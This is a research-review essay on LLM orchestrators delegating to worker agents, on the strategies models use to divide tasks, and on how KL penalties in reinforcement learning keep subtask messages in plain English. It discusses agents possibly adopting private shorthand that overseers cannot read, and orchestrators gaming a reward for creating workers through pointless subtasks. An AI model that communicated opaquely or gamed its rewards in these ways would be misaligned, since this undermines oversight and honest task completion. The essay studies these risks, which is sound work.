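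Replies can fail in the same way. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which connector arrived. If there are two equally likely types and each agent reports its probability that they match, both truthfully report 50%. Each understands the other's report but learns nothing from it. On 60 test cases of this general kind, combining such probabilities gave the right answer 44 times, while passing on the underlying specifications gave it all 60 times.

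### Messages that the reader does not act on

The hardest case to spot is a sensible message that has no effect. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained from scratch on simple two-player games with a message channel. Some agents sent messages that accurately reflected their next move, but the other agent's behaviour did not depend on those messages. Lowe and colleagues call the sender's half of communication positive signalling and the receiver's half positive listening. Most of the measures they reviewed covered only signalling. To measure listening, they changed the message, kept the rest of the situation the same, and checked whether the receiver's action changed.

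Pretrained readers can fail this test too, as experiments on robot controllers show. Developers build these controllers by further training models that already understand images and text to carry out written instructions. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a simulated robot given "xxx" instead of an instruction still reached for the salad dressing, as in training. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) attributes this to how much the scene reveals about the task. With unreadable instructions, one controller succeeded in 100% of tasks where the objects present indicated the job, and in 10% where a single scene allowed ten different goals. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a simple classifier could still identify the type of instruction from a controller's internal state with over 99% accuracy, so the information had reached the network but mostly did not affect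 its behaviour.

Controllers differ in how much they rely on the subtask description. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that random sentences lowered success for all four controllers it covered. Still, controllers tend to rely on the description less when something else already indicates the task.

A language-model worker that receives only a subtask message has little else to go on, so it depends on the message more than a robot with a camera does. It is more likely to ignore the message if it also sees the original question or has strong memories of the subject. Stojanovska and colleagues recorded a similar problem in the other direction, with an orchestrator rejecting a worker's report. The worker correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator remembered 2022 and reasoned, "Subagent is wrong."

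A model may also try to use a message and fail. Chu and Shen sent a model a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compressed code and asked for one entry. The model answered correctly in 22 of 25 cases with a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens, and in all 25 with a limit of 32,768.

Lowe and colleagues' test also works on language models. A developer can change the subtask message to ask for the film's director instead of its release year, then run the worker again. If the reply is still "1962", the worker is answering something other than the message.

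## Whether pretrained models know how to divide work

Pretraining can protect delegation from collapse only if it supplies both a shared language and a good prior over strategy. The prior covers whether to split a task, where to split it, what each worker should return and how to combine the replies.

### Two tools and a small context window

Sandlund looked for such a prior with the two-tool setup described earlier, in which a model answers a question about a document by reading slices of it or spawning copies of itself. Everything an instance reads and writes must fit within a fixed budget, 8,000 tokens in the main tests, or the attempt ends. Each copy has the same tools and budget, and returns only its final answer. The instructions explain the tools but give no advice on splitting the document, because Sandlund wanted the model to decide.

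One of Sandlund's example questions shows why the choice is hard. It asks how many sections of a document contain more "named" sentences (those with a proper noun) than unnamed ones. Suppose the orchestrator cuts the document in half and sends each worker one half with the original question. The cut falls inside section 4, which has three named sentences and one unnamed before the cut, and four unnamed after it. The first worker counts section 4 and the second does not. Each worker is right about its half, but the total wrongly includes section 4, which has three named sentences and five unnamed. The orchestrator should have asked for both counts in every section, added the two workers' counts for section 4, and then compared named with unnamed.

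Untrained models mostly did not work this way. Besides passing on the question unchanged, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (a fairly small open model), GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 sometimes tried to read the whole document themselves, even when the prompt gave a budget shorter than the document. Claude Opus 4.6 did better, since it considered its budget and gave workers separate ranges to read. But it spawned so many workers that a test of 100 questions cost $300, and it still overcounted.

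Sandlund concludes that models have a "weak prior" for splitting up context. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and in Sandlund's view later agent training does not teach it how to divide a task. Sandlund contrasts this with Recursive Language Models, an earlier system in which models handle long documents by writing programs and so can draw on their extensive training on code. A model that would write a correct loop over forty chunks of text may not give forty workers the same instructions in English.

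This judgement rests more on observation than on measurement. Sandlund published no scores for untrained models using the two tools, and compared the trained model with models that received the entire document. The untrained models may also have been more capable than they appeared, since their instructions were bare and a sentence or two of advice might have improved the results. The weakness is not permanent. Sandlund notes that OpenAI has trained multi-agent behaviour directly and has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem.

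### Models that have to delegate

*SwarmBench* tests how well a model divides work separately from how inclined it is to delegate, because its orchestrators cannot do the work themselves. An orchestrator has no tools for the task and sees only part of the material. It creates workers, gives each a role and a subtask, picks a model for each from a pool of six small ones, and combines their replies. The 400 problems range from downloading the right files among decoys to finding the cause of a software failure in its logs.

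Average scores for the ten orchestrators ranged from 25.2 for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 50.5 for GPT-5.4. The small worker models averaged between 17.9 and 24.4 working alone. Dividing the work does not explain this whole gap, because most of the orchestrators are stronger models than the workers and the teams spent more money. A fairer test compared a single Claude Haiku 4.5 with a team orchestrated by Haiku on the same budget. The team won on three of four tasks, scoring 40.5 against 31.3 at writing long documents, but lost on finding the cause of software failures.

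A language model also graded how well each orchestrator split up tasks, delegated them and combined the results. Its grades correlated with a human annotator's at between 0.68 and 0.80. The orchestrators scored lowest on combining results.

Written advice helped the models. In SwarmBench, a language model summarised GPT-5.4's runs into notes on workflows, practical tips and the strengths of each worker model. Adding these notes to GPT-5.4's context raised its score on software failures from 10.0 to 16.4, and on long documents from 48.2 to 54.7. The same notes raised the scores of four other orchestrators in 14 of 16 cases. So the models could act at once on a description of a good strategy, even though they had not come up with it. The gains may be somewhat inflated, since the notes came from runs on the same benchmark.

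The notes did not carry over well between tasks. Claude Haiku scored 19.1 on wide searches with no notes and 23.6 with notes from earlier wide searches, but only 11.4 with notes from reading long collections of documents. A division of work that suits one task can be a poor one for another, so a strong prior over strategy has to cover which division suits which task.

A small orchestrator can improve the results of a stronger model. In *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B directed workers running the much stronger Gemini 3 Flash. Together they answered 57.0% of the questions in GAIA, a set of practical research questions, compared with 49.1% for Gemini 3 Flash alone. The combination also cost about five times as much per question. When Gemini 3 Flash was the orchestrator too, accuracy reached 80.0%, so much of the gain came from how the stronger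 model divided the work.

Ruan and colleagues also tested how much an orchestrator should tell its workers. On 50 GAIA questions, the system scored 86% when workers received only an instruction, 84% when they also received everything the orchestrator had seen, and 96% when the orchestrator selected what to pass on. Selecting the context gained only five or six questions over the other two settings, but this suggests that choosing the context for a subtask is part of dividing the work well.

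### Why Sandlund began with demonstrations

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen strategies the model already tries. Suppose the starting model finds a useful division of work once in 1,000 attempts, and training makes eight attempts at each question. On more than 99% of questions, no attempt will contain that division, so training cannot reinforce it. Sandlund judged exploration in current methods too weak to overcome this without a great deal of computation.

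Rewarding the workers is also a problem. The usual methods compare several attempts at the same question, but workers in different attempts often receive different subtasks, so it is unclear which workers to compare.

Sandlund therefore trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on worked examples generated by recent Claude models. For questions where order doesn't matter, such as counting, each agent splits its range in two and gives each half to a worker, until the ranges are short enough to read. When order matters, as with a running total, an agent reads one slice, updates the result and passes it on with the rest of the document. Agents also learned to read past the end of a range to finish an item that the cut had split.

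The table compares the trained model, which never had more than 8,000 tokens in any one context, with models that received the full document. RULER mostly tests finding and tracking facts in long text. OOLONG-synth questions require classifying many items and counting the results.

| Document length in tokens | 10K | 20K | 40K | 80K | 160K | 320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, trained model | 94.9 | 94.9 | 92.9 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 85.8 |
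| RULER, GPT-5.4 | 95.4 | 93.8 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 92.9 | 95.4 |
| OOLONG-synth, trained model | 60.6 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 56.1 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| OOLONG-synth, GPT-5.4 | 71.8 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 47.9 |
| OOLONG-synth, same model before training | 53.6 | 55.8 | 38.8 | – | – | – |

*Scores in percent in Sandlund's tests.*

Sandlund describes the trained model as equal to GPT-5.4 on OOLONG-synth once documents exceed 40,000 tokens, but it was ahead at 80,000 tokens, nine points behind at 160,000 and almost level at 320,000. There were only 30 questions at each length. More strikingly, the strategy still worked on documents more than twenty times as long as those in training, none of which exceeded 14,000 tokens.

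The training examples also taught the model a strategy that worked poorly on long texts. On a RULER task that asks for the most common words in a text, the model's score fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000. For such questions, the examples had shown workers reporting shortened word counts to save space. But a word that is fairly common throughout the document may not stand out in any one slice, so it can drop out of the count. The agents understood each other's messages, but the strategy they had learned left out counts they needed.

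Ruan and colleagues also used demonstrations, training Qwen3-8B on 2,000 examples of Gemini 3 Flash acting as an orchestrator. This raised accuracy on GAIA from 57.0% to 68.5%. The trained orchestrator also made 56% more attempts, and the cost per question rose from $0.36 to $0.68, so some of the gain may have come from trying more times.

### What reinforcement learning did to the strategy

Sandlund then tried reinforcement learning on top of the demonstrations, with a language model judging each worker's attempt. Gandhi and colleagues had also used a language model as the judge, starting from a model that already delegated to some extent. Sandlund's results were erratic, and the model settled on simpler strategies that lowered its overall performance. Sandlund suspects that better comparisons between workers and more computation would help.

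One likely cause is that an elaborate division has more places to fail. If a question needs sixteen workers and each is independently right 95% of the time, all sixteen are right only 44% of the time. A cruder method may then get more reward early in training, until the workers improve enough for the better division to get more.

#### Kimi K2.5 and serial collapse

The Kimi Team had a much larger budget and met a similar problem, which *Kimi K2.5* (2026) calls serial collapse. The orchestrator falls back on doing everything itself, much as one option can grow to cover a whole task. Kimi's announcement of the model calls this a common failure.

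The team froze the workers, as mentioned earlier, because a wrong final answer does not reveal which worker failed and a right one can hide a worker's mistake. Training then had only the orchestrator to credit or blame. To save computation, the team began with small workers and later moved to larger ones. The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

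The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. The first, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating workers, so that it tries delegation often enough to learn from it. But an orchestrator could collect this reward by giving many workers pointless subtasks, which the team calls spurious parallelism. The middle term, r_finish, is meant to prevent this by rewarding subtasks that workers complete, but a worker can easily complete a pointless subtask.

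During training the team gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end only the final result earned reward. By the argument about collapse, an orchestrator should then have no reason to keep a division it can do without. The team made division necessary by including many training tasks too large for a single agent to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls. The step limit counted critical steps, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest worker in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three workers that take 40 steps each, it uses 41 critical steps, although the agents take 121 steps in all. If the workers take 100, 10 and 10 steps, it uses 101. Adding workers with trivial jobs would not reduce that number, so the measure favours dividing work evenly over using more workers.

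The team reports that accuracy and parallelism both rose steadily during training. On broad web searches, the score rose from 72.8% for a single agent to 79.0% for the swarm, which was also up to 4.5 times faster. It is unclear how much each measure contributed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that the team has not published enough about its data and ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) for others to reproduce the method. The survey also describes r_parallel as a reward for real speed-ups, while the Kimi Team describes it as a reward for creating workers. The team's description fits better with its worry about spurious parallelism, because a reward for speed would not encourage pointless workers.

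Kimi K2.5 seems to have kept its tendency to divide work among many workers. On SwarmBench it ran more workers at once than any other orchestrator, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved more time with slightly fewer workers, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. Kimi K2.5 ranked ninth of ten in average accuracy. It had trained with different workers and under different rules, which may explain much of this, but its results show that a model can delegate readily without delegating well.

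#### A planner that keeps its subgoal too long

In a smaller experiment, *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the choice between continuing a subgoal and starting a new one. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cleaning a cup and putting it in a cabinet. At each turn the model writes KEEP or SWITCH, then its current subgoal, then an action. A single instance does all of this in one context, so this is planning rather than delegation, but it raises the same question of how to divide a task.

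Before reinforcement learning, the model completed 8.3% of the tasks with an ordinary prompt and 2.9% with one that required subgoals. After standard reinforcement learning, it completed 68.2% without subgoals and 81.3% with them. The researchers' full method, which scores subgoals, switches and actions separately, reached 95.3%.

That last figure depended on a small charge for every turn on which the model kept its subgoal.

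| Charge per kept turn | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 76.6% | 90.9% | 92.9% | 95.3% | 92.6% | 91.8% |

*Success on ALFWorld in Peng and colleagues.*

Without the penalty, the method did no better than standard reinforcement learning with the same prompt. Peng and colleagues added the penalty partly to stop the model from committing to one subgoal for a whole episode. If that was the problem, it was the form of option collapse in which one option covers the entire task. Their penalty does the opposite of the deliberation cost, which penalizes an agent for stopping an option.

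The diagnosis that one subgoal took over is plausible. The rule here compares the value of continuing with the average value of choosing a new subgoal, so it can push either way, whereas the option-critic update pushes towards stopping. A model that writes poor subgoals early in training would gain little from switching, while keeping a subgoal only requires copying it. However, Peng and colleagues published only success rates for the run without a charge, not how often the model switched, so the table does not confirm the diagnosis.

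The penalty may also have helped by rewarding quick completion. A successful task earned 10 points, while keeping one subgoal throughout an episode of the maximum 50 turns would lose up to 15 points at 0.3 a turn, before any discounting.

The model switched subgoals often early in training, then settled into keeping them for several turns, even though switching at every turn would have avoided the penalty entirely. In one example, it kept "find and cool a cup" while it searched three countertops, and moved on once it had the cup. This supports the optimistic argument, because nobody had scored the subgoals themselves. The switching rates are weaker evidence, because a model could also avoid the penalty by answering SWITCH and rewording the same subgoal.

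#### Rewarding the division itself

Other researchers reward good division directly. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) argues that dividing a problem, solving the parts and evaluating the results each need their own training signal, because scoring each subtask's result does not show whether the division was sensible. Its method beat other recursive agents by 5.4 and 13.1 points on two benchmarks. The paper credits most of the gain to training the model to write its own marking criteria, so the result is not strong evidence for rewarding division alone. *E³-Orch* (2026) gives the orchestrator a separate reward for the completeness of its plan, alongside rewards for task performance and cost.

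### Anchoring a model to a weak strategy

Pretrained models can follow advice about dividing work, and they have some ability to divide it when there is no alternative. They are less reliable at deciding when to delegate and what to ask workers to return. Developers have had to teach these skills through demonstrations, written notes or extra rewards, and in Sandlund's attempt, reinforcement learning weakened what the demonstrations had taught.

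This is awkward for the third premise, because a KL penalty charges the model most for adopting the strategies it lacks. Suppose again that the starting model finds a useful division once in 1,000 attempts, and that training would raise this to 90%. Counting only that choice, the divergence is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.999) ≈ 6.12 − 0.23 = 5.89 nats,

compared with 0.37 nats for a model that started at 50%. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.59 for the first model and 0.04 for the second. If the division raises the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 80%, using it 90% of the time adds 0.36 to the average reward. That is worth it for the model that already delegated half the time, but not for the one that almost never did.

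Lowering β to 0.01 removes the obstacle by reducing the penalty for the first model to about 0.06. Peng and colleagues used that value when they trained their model from 2.9% to 95.3%, so it left plenty of room for the strategy to change. But a penalty that weak also protects the meaning of subtask messages less.

A developer could instead teach the strategy first and use the resulting model as the reference. The penalty would then protect the new way of dividing work, and might have countered the drift towards simpler strategies that Sandlund saw. It would also protect the faults in the demonstrations, so a model that had learned to pass shortened word counts upward would be penalised for learning to keep the full ones.

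## How a KL penalty ties a model to its starting point

The choice of reference model matters because a KL penalty measures every change against it. The third premise is that this penalty can preserve the meaning of subtask messages while reinforcement learning improves the rest of what a model does. The mathematics supports a version of that claim. If training reached the best possible policy under the penalty, the model would change its habits only where the added reward outweighed the penalty. But the penalty's strength depends on its coefficient, and many recent training recipes set that coefficient close to zero or drop the penalty.

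### The best policy under the penalty

Let π₀(x) be the probability that the reference model gives to an output x, and π(x) the probability that the trained model gives to it. An output here is a whole attempt at a task, including any subtask messages, and r(x) is its reward. Training with the penalty maximises

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[r(x)] is the average reward over the trained model's outputs. The policy that maximises J is

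π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each output's probability scaled up according to its reward. An output that earns β more reward than another gains on it by a factor of e, about 2.7.

The proof takes two lines. Writing out the divergence of any policy π from π* gives

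KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − E[r(x)]/β + ln Z

and rearranging gives J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so J is highest there. As Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, emphasises, this means that penalised training amounts to matching a target distribution, although it looks like a search for reward.

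Korbak and colleagues interpret this formula as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, the evidence is the supposition that the model behaves optimally, exp(r(x)/β) is how strongly that evidence favours output x, and the best policy is the posterior. This explains why the reference model's habits survive where the reward does not distinguish between outputs, since evidence that favours two outputs equally leaves their odds unchanged. Korbak and colleagues concede that this interpretation gives little guidance on choosing β.

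### What reward does without the penalty

With β at zero, the objective no longer depends on the reference model. Suppose one subtask message leads to a correct answer 81% of the time and another does so 80% of the time. A policy that maximises reward sends the first message every time, even if the reference model gave the second a thousand times the probability. Korbak and colleagues point out that neither better exploration nor a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would prevent this. The objective does not reward variety, so any probability on a slightly worse output lowers the expected reward.

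A pass-or-fail reward is a little different, because many outputs tie for the top score. Dymetman notes that a model repeating one memorised correct answer then gets the same score as a model that keeps all its ways of being correct. Training still usually pushes towards repetition. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) observe in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that methods that learn from a model's own attempts tend to concentrate on a smaller set of them.

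The penalty preserves the reference model's relative probabilities for outputs that earn equal reward. Two correct outputs get the same multiplier, so if the reference model was five times as likely to write one as the other, the best penalised policy is too. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with 100 possible actions in four blocks, two of which earned equal reward. The policy trained with reinforcement learning kept using both rewarded blocks whenever β was above zero.

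### A pass-or-fail example

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the formula implies that training multiplies the reference model's odds of success by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,026.

If the reference model solves a task 1% of the time, its odds of success are 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 22,026 gives about 222 to 1, a success rate of 99.6%. If the reference model solves a task once in a million attempts, the odds after training are only about 0.022 to 1, a success rate of 2.2%. The best policy succeeds half the time when the reference model's success rate is about one in 22,000.

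| Success rate of the reference model | Success rate of the best policy | Divergence needed to always succeed | Penalty for that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.995% | 0.7 nats | 0.07 |
| 1% | 99.6% | 4.6 nats | 0.46 |
| 1 in 22,000 | 50% | 10.0 nats | 1.00 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 13.8 nats | 1.38 |

*The effect of a KL penalty with β = 0.1 on a pass-or-fail task.*

The pattern follows from the last two columns. Suppose a model produces only the reference model's successful outputs, in their original proportions. On the 1% task, each correct output becomes 100 times as likely, so the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is ln 100 for every output the model writes, and the KL divergence is 4.6 nats. In general, the divergence is minus the log of the starting success rate, and Dymetman proves that no model that always succeeds can have a smaller one. For the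 one-in-a-million task, this minimum is 13.8 nats, which gives a penalty of 1.38. The reward for always succeeding is only 1, so the best policy mostly leaves the task unsolved.

These figures also help measure unnecessary change. If a model goes from 1% to perfect accuracy and ends 60 nats from its reference, the gain in accuracy requires only 4.6 of those nats. The other 55 or so come from changes in style, strategy or wording that the task did not require.

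The effect of a given β depends on the task. Dymetman calculates that to reach 90% success, β should be about 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. A developer who uses one coefficient for a whole training set therefore holds the model more tightly on hard questions than on easy ones.

Even when the penalty permits a large improvement, training can reinforce only the successes it finds, as with the rare strategies in the previous section. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this limit in 910 runs across thirteen variants of a training recipe, one of which used a KL penalty with β = 1. In every variant, the number of groups of attempts with at least one success explained the results better than the number of problems or attempts.

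### Strategy and wording

The formula treats an output as a single unit, but a subtask message combines a choice of what to ask for with a choice of words. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, group a model's responses by the decision each expresses, such as which test to run next. The total divergence then splits into a part for how often the model makes each decision and a part for how it words each decision. If the reward depends only on the decision, rewording adds to the penalty without raising the reward, so the best policy changes how often the model makes each decision and leaves the wording of each decision unchanged.

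Ideally for the optimist, an orchestrator would learn to ask for the film's year after identifying the ruler, and still phrase the request as the starting model would. This holds only if the different phrasings work equally well, but an orchestrator may find one that works better.

If the worker is frozen, each message has a fixed chance of leading to a correct answer, and that chance acts as the message's reward. Suppose a private shorthand succeeds 100% of the time and plain English 80%. The optimal policy under the penalty then multiplies the reference model's odds of shorthand over English by exp(0.2/β), where β is the penalty's weight. If the reference model wrote the shorthand a millionth as often as English, the shorthand stays rare at β = 0.1, where the factor is 7.4. At β = 0.01 the factor is about 485 million, and the policy writes the shorthand about 485 times as often as English.

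The same calculation applies to strategy. The best policy would use the previous section's one-in-1,000 division of work only 5% of the time at β = 0.1, but almost always at β = 0.01. A coefficient low enough for the model to adopt a rare good strategy is therefore also low enough for it to adopt a rare private wording, if the wording brings a large enough gain. The optimistic case requires strategy to bring much larger gains than wording. That may well be true of a frozen worker that already reads English competently, since a shorthand would improve little.

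### How close real training comes

These results describe the best policy, and training may not reach it. Song and Zhu measured the gap with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on two simplified tasks. In one, the model chose which of eight safety tests to run next, and in the other, it chose among twelve checkpoints in a physics problem. The reward depended only on the destination. They trained for eight rounds and compared the probability of every choice with the formula's prediction.

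The predicted changes correlated with the measured ones at 0.76 on the first task and 0.89 on the second. But the model moved only about a third as far as the formula allowed, as if the penalty had been three times as strong. Training came close to the predicted policy when β was 1.5 or more, and Song and Zhu attribute the shortfall at lower values to the limited number of training steps. So with a weak penalty, a model may stay near its reference mostly because training stopped. Nicolicioiu and colleagues make a similar point about training without an explicit penalty. In both cases, longer training would remove this protection.

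Training can also settle on a policy quite unlike the target. Dymetman built a tiny model that writes three-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary and succeeds when the first and last tokens match. The model sees only the previous token when it chooses the next, so it chooses the last token without seeing the first. At β = 0.5, the model spread its outputs over about 19 of the 27 possible sequences. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it wrote one sequence 97% of the time, although the target policy would have used all nine correct ones.

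A language model can remember its first token, so it does not have this particular limitation. Dymetman argues more broadly that a model can easily learn to repeat a few safe outputs, but has difficulty keeping every correct output in its original proportion. As β shrinks, the objective weights success far more heavily than closeness to the reference, and the model learns to repeat a few safe outputs. Even a version of the toy model that could represent the target exactly collapsed when β was small enough. The result that equally good wordings keep their old proportions is therefore least reliable at the low coefficients that leave room for new strategies.

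### The two directions of KL

As the earlier example of delegating or searching showed, the standard penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀), penalizes a model only lightly for dropping old habits and most heavily for doing things the reference model almost never did. The reverse, KL(π₀ ‖ π), penalizes dropping old habits heavily and adding new ones lightly.

With β = 0.1, the best policy on the one-in-a-million task succeeds 2.2% of the time under the standard penalty and 90% of the time when the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence is reversed. It still fails 10% of the time under the reversed penalty because the reference model nearly always failed, and that penalty grows without limit as the policy's failure rate approaches zero. On the 1% task, the standard penalty gives the higher success rate, at 99.6% compared with about 90% for the reversed one.

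The standard direction of the KL penalty guards better against unfamiliar wording in subtask messages. The reversed direction, which Sullivan and Koller use to measure language drift, keeps ordinary English among the messages the model can produce, but allows the model to develop a new code alongside it.

The direction a recipe uses is not always clear. Many recipes use GRPO, an algorithm that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same question. GRPO was intended to use the standard penalty, which it estimates from samples as ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference model's probability for the sample divided by the trained model's. This estimate is correct on average when the samples come from the current policy. But training uses the estimate's gradient, and *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that this gradient corresponds to the reversed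 direction. This happens because the gradient leaves out the effect of policy changes on which outputs the model writes.

Weighting each sample by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled restores the standard KL direction. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes this correction and gives stability as the reason. Without the correction, a token that training had made very unlikely could produce a huge, noisy update. Papers also name the two directions differently. Vojnovic and Yun call KL(π₀ ‖ π) the reverse KL, while *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) uses that name for KL(π ‖ π₀).

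GRPO in its original form also divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun note that this effectively multiplies β by that standard deviation. On a task that a model solves 1% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so a β set to 0.1 acts more like 0.01. This fits a result in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, where adding the penalty while also dividing the rewards did about as much harm as doing neither.

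### Resetting the reference

As training moves the model further from a fixed reference, the KL penalty grows until it cancels any new gains in reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that this stalls standard training after a few hundred steps. The usual fix is to replace the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained, which resets the penalty to zero.

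Song and Zhu show that, in the ideal case, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r(x)/β), starting from where the previous round ended. After m rounds the total multiplier is exp(m · r(x)/β), the same as one round with a coefficient of β/m. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 are therefore equivalent to one round at 0.01. The one-in-a-million task, which reached 2.2% in the first round, would reach 99.8% after a reset and a second round.

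In theory, resets weaken the penalty but keep its best property, which is that equally rewarded outputs stay in their original proportions. In practice, a reset also builds any accidental drift into the reference model. If the first round of training happened to favour an odd phrasing, the new reference model favours it too, and the penalty then discourages a return to the original phrasing. The model can therefore diverge only slightly in each round and still finish far from where it started.

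*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference each round with keeping the original reference and reducing β to β/i in round i. The two methods have the same ideal result, but resets did better in the experiment. The paper attributes this to each reset holding the policy close to the good region found in the previous round. This helps task performance, but it is a concern for preserving the original meaning of messages, because the penalty then keeps the policy close to the previous round's result instead of the original model.

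### What recent recipes do

Published coefficients range over several orders of magnitude. For each one, the last column of the table uses the frozen-worker calculation to give the extra success rate a wording would need to become as common as plain English in the best policy, if the reference model uses that wording a millionth as often. The column assumes a pass-or-fail reward, the standard direction of KL and no reset.

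| Recipe | β | Reference model | Extra success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReviewGuard* (2026) | 0.1 | Frozen throughout | 138 points, which is impossible |
| Common GRPO setting | 0.04 | Usually the model before reinforcement learning | 55 points |
| *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), 32-billion-parameter version | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps | 1.4 points |
| *Scaling Up RL* (2025) | 0.0001 | Reset when progress stalls or reverses | 0.14 points |
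| *DeepTool* (2026) and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) | 0 | None | Any gain |

*KL penalties in published training recipes.*

With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001, an improvement of less than two percentage points would outweigh a million-to-one preference for English, so the penalty does little to keep a message close to its original wording. Resets weaken it further.

Developers who keep the penalty mostly do so to make training stable. *Scaling Up RL*, an NVIDIA report on unusually long training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, uses it to stop the model from settling too early on a narrow set of outputs. According to the report, methods such as DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, omit the penalty on the grounds that models naturally move away from their starting point as they learn long chains of thought. The report argues that this reasoning mainly suits models that have had no supervised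 fine-tuning, whereas NVIDIA's starting model already reasoned coherently and so had more to lose. The same would apply to a model that has already learned to delegate from demonstrations.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* varies the strength of the penalty by subject, and reports that a weak penalty or none could give better results in mathematics. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), by contrast, found that GRPO's error rose during training without the penalty, in small models trained from scratch with a reward only at the end of each attempt. But the penalty in that experiment compared the model with the snapshot that had just generated the attempts, so it limited the size of each step and did not tie the model to a fixed starting point.

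Other projects omit the penalty for practical reasons. *Aryabhata 2*, a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without it because the model being trained and the reference model could not both fit in the memory of the two GPUs used. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) reports that many recent projects omit the penalty because GRPO already includes clipping, which removes the incentive to change an output's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in one update.

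Clipping compares the policy with a recent version of itself, so it does not replace a reference model. Small changes in the same direction can still accumulate. If each update raised a token's probability by 20%, that probability would rise from one in a million to near certainty after about 76 updates, and training runs often last for thousands.

Among these recipes, *ReviewGuard* comes closest to what the optimist has in mind. It trains a model to help with peer review and keeps the reference frozen, with β at 0.1, to preserve the model's existing abilities. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small model trained with a stronger penalty (a higher β) stayed closer to its reference but explored less. The paper argues that the penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. A change of strategy can therefore add as many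 nats of KL divergence as a change in what a word means.

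## Whether staying close in probability keeps the meaning

The third premise holds only if a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference model also keeps using words as that model does. The best evidence for this comes from games and driving, where researchers have used similar penalties to train agents that cooperate with people.

### Agents that keep human conventions

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. This works well in chess, where a strategy that no copy can beat is also hard for a person to beat. But when agents have to cooperate, the copies can settle on conventions that nobody else follows. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example, because agents that learned to talk to each other from scratch would almost certainly not end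 up speaking English.

The usual remedy is to penalize KL divergence from an anchor, a frozen policy trained to imitate people. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) first used an anchor to guide the search for good moves. In chess and Go, the anchored search played better and predicted human moves better than imitation alone.

Bakhtin and colleagues then built the penalty into self-play training for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players must cooperate with their rivals to win. They used a version that forbids talking, so players can signal only through their moves. The penalty was KL(policy ‖ anchor), with the terms in the standard order for language models. In 200 games, each with one agent and six people, the two anchored agents averaged 27% and 26% of the points. An equal share is 14%, and an agent trained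 by self-play from scratch averaged 13%.

Another of their agents is a closer parallel to a language model because it started from a policy that imitated people and then trained by self-play. With no penalty for departing from that policy, it moved away from human play as training went on. It scored 15% against a mixed population of other programs, while the anchored agents scored 28% and 29%.

Driving also has conventions. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained an anchor on 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They trained a new policy from scratch on 200 recorded traffic scenes, with the policy controlling every car. Each car received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and 0 otherwise. The training loss included KL(anchor ‖ policy) with a weight of 0.06; the Diplomacy work used the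 opposite order.

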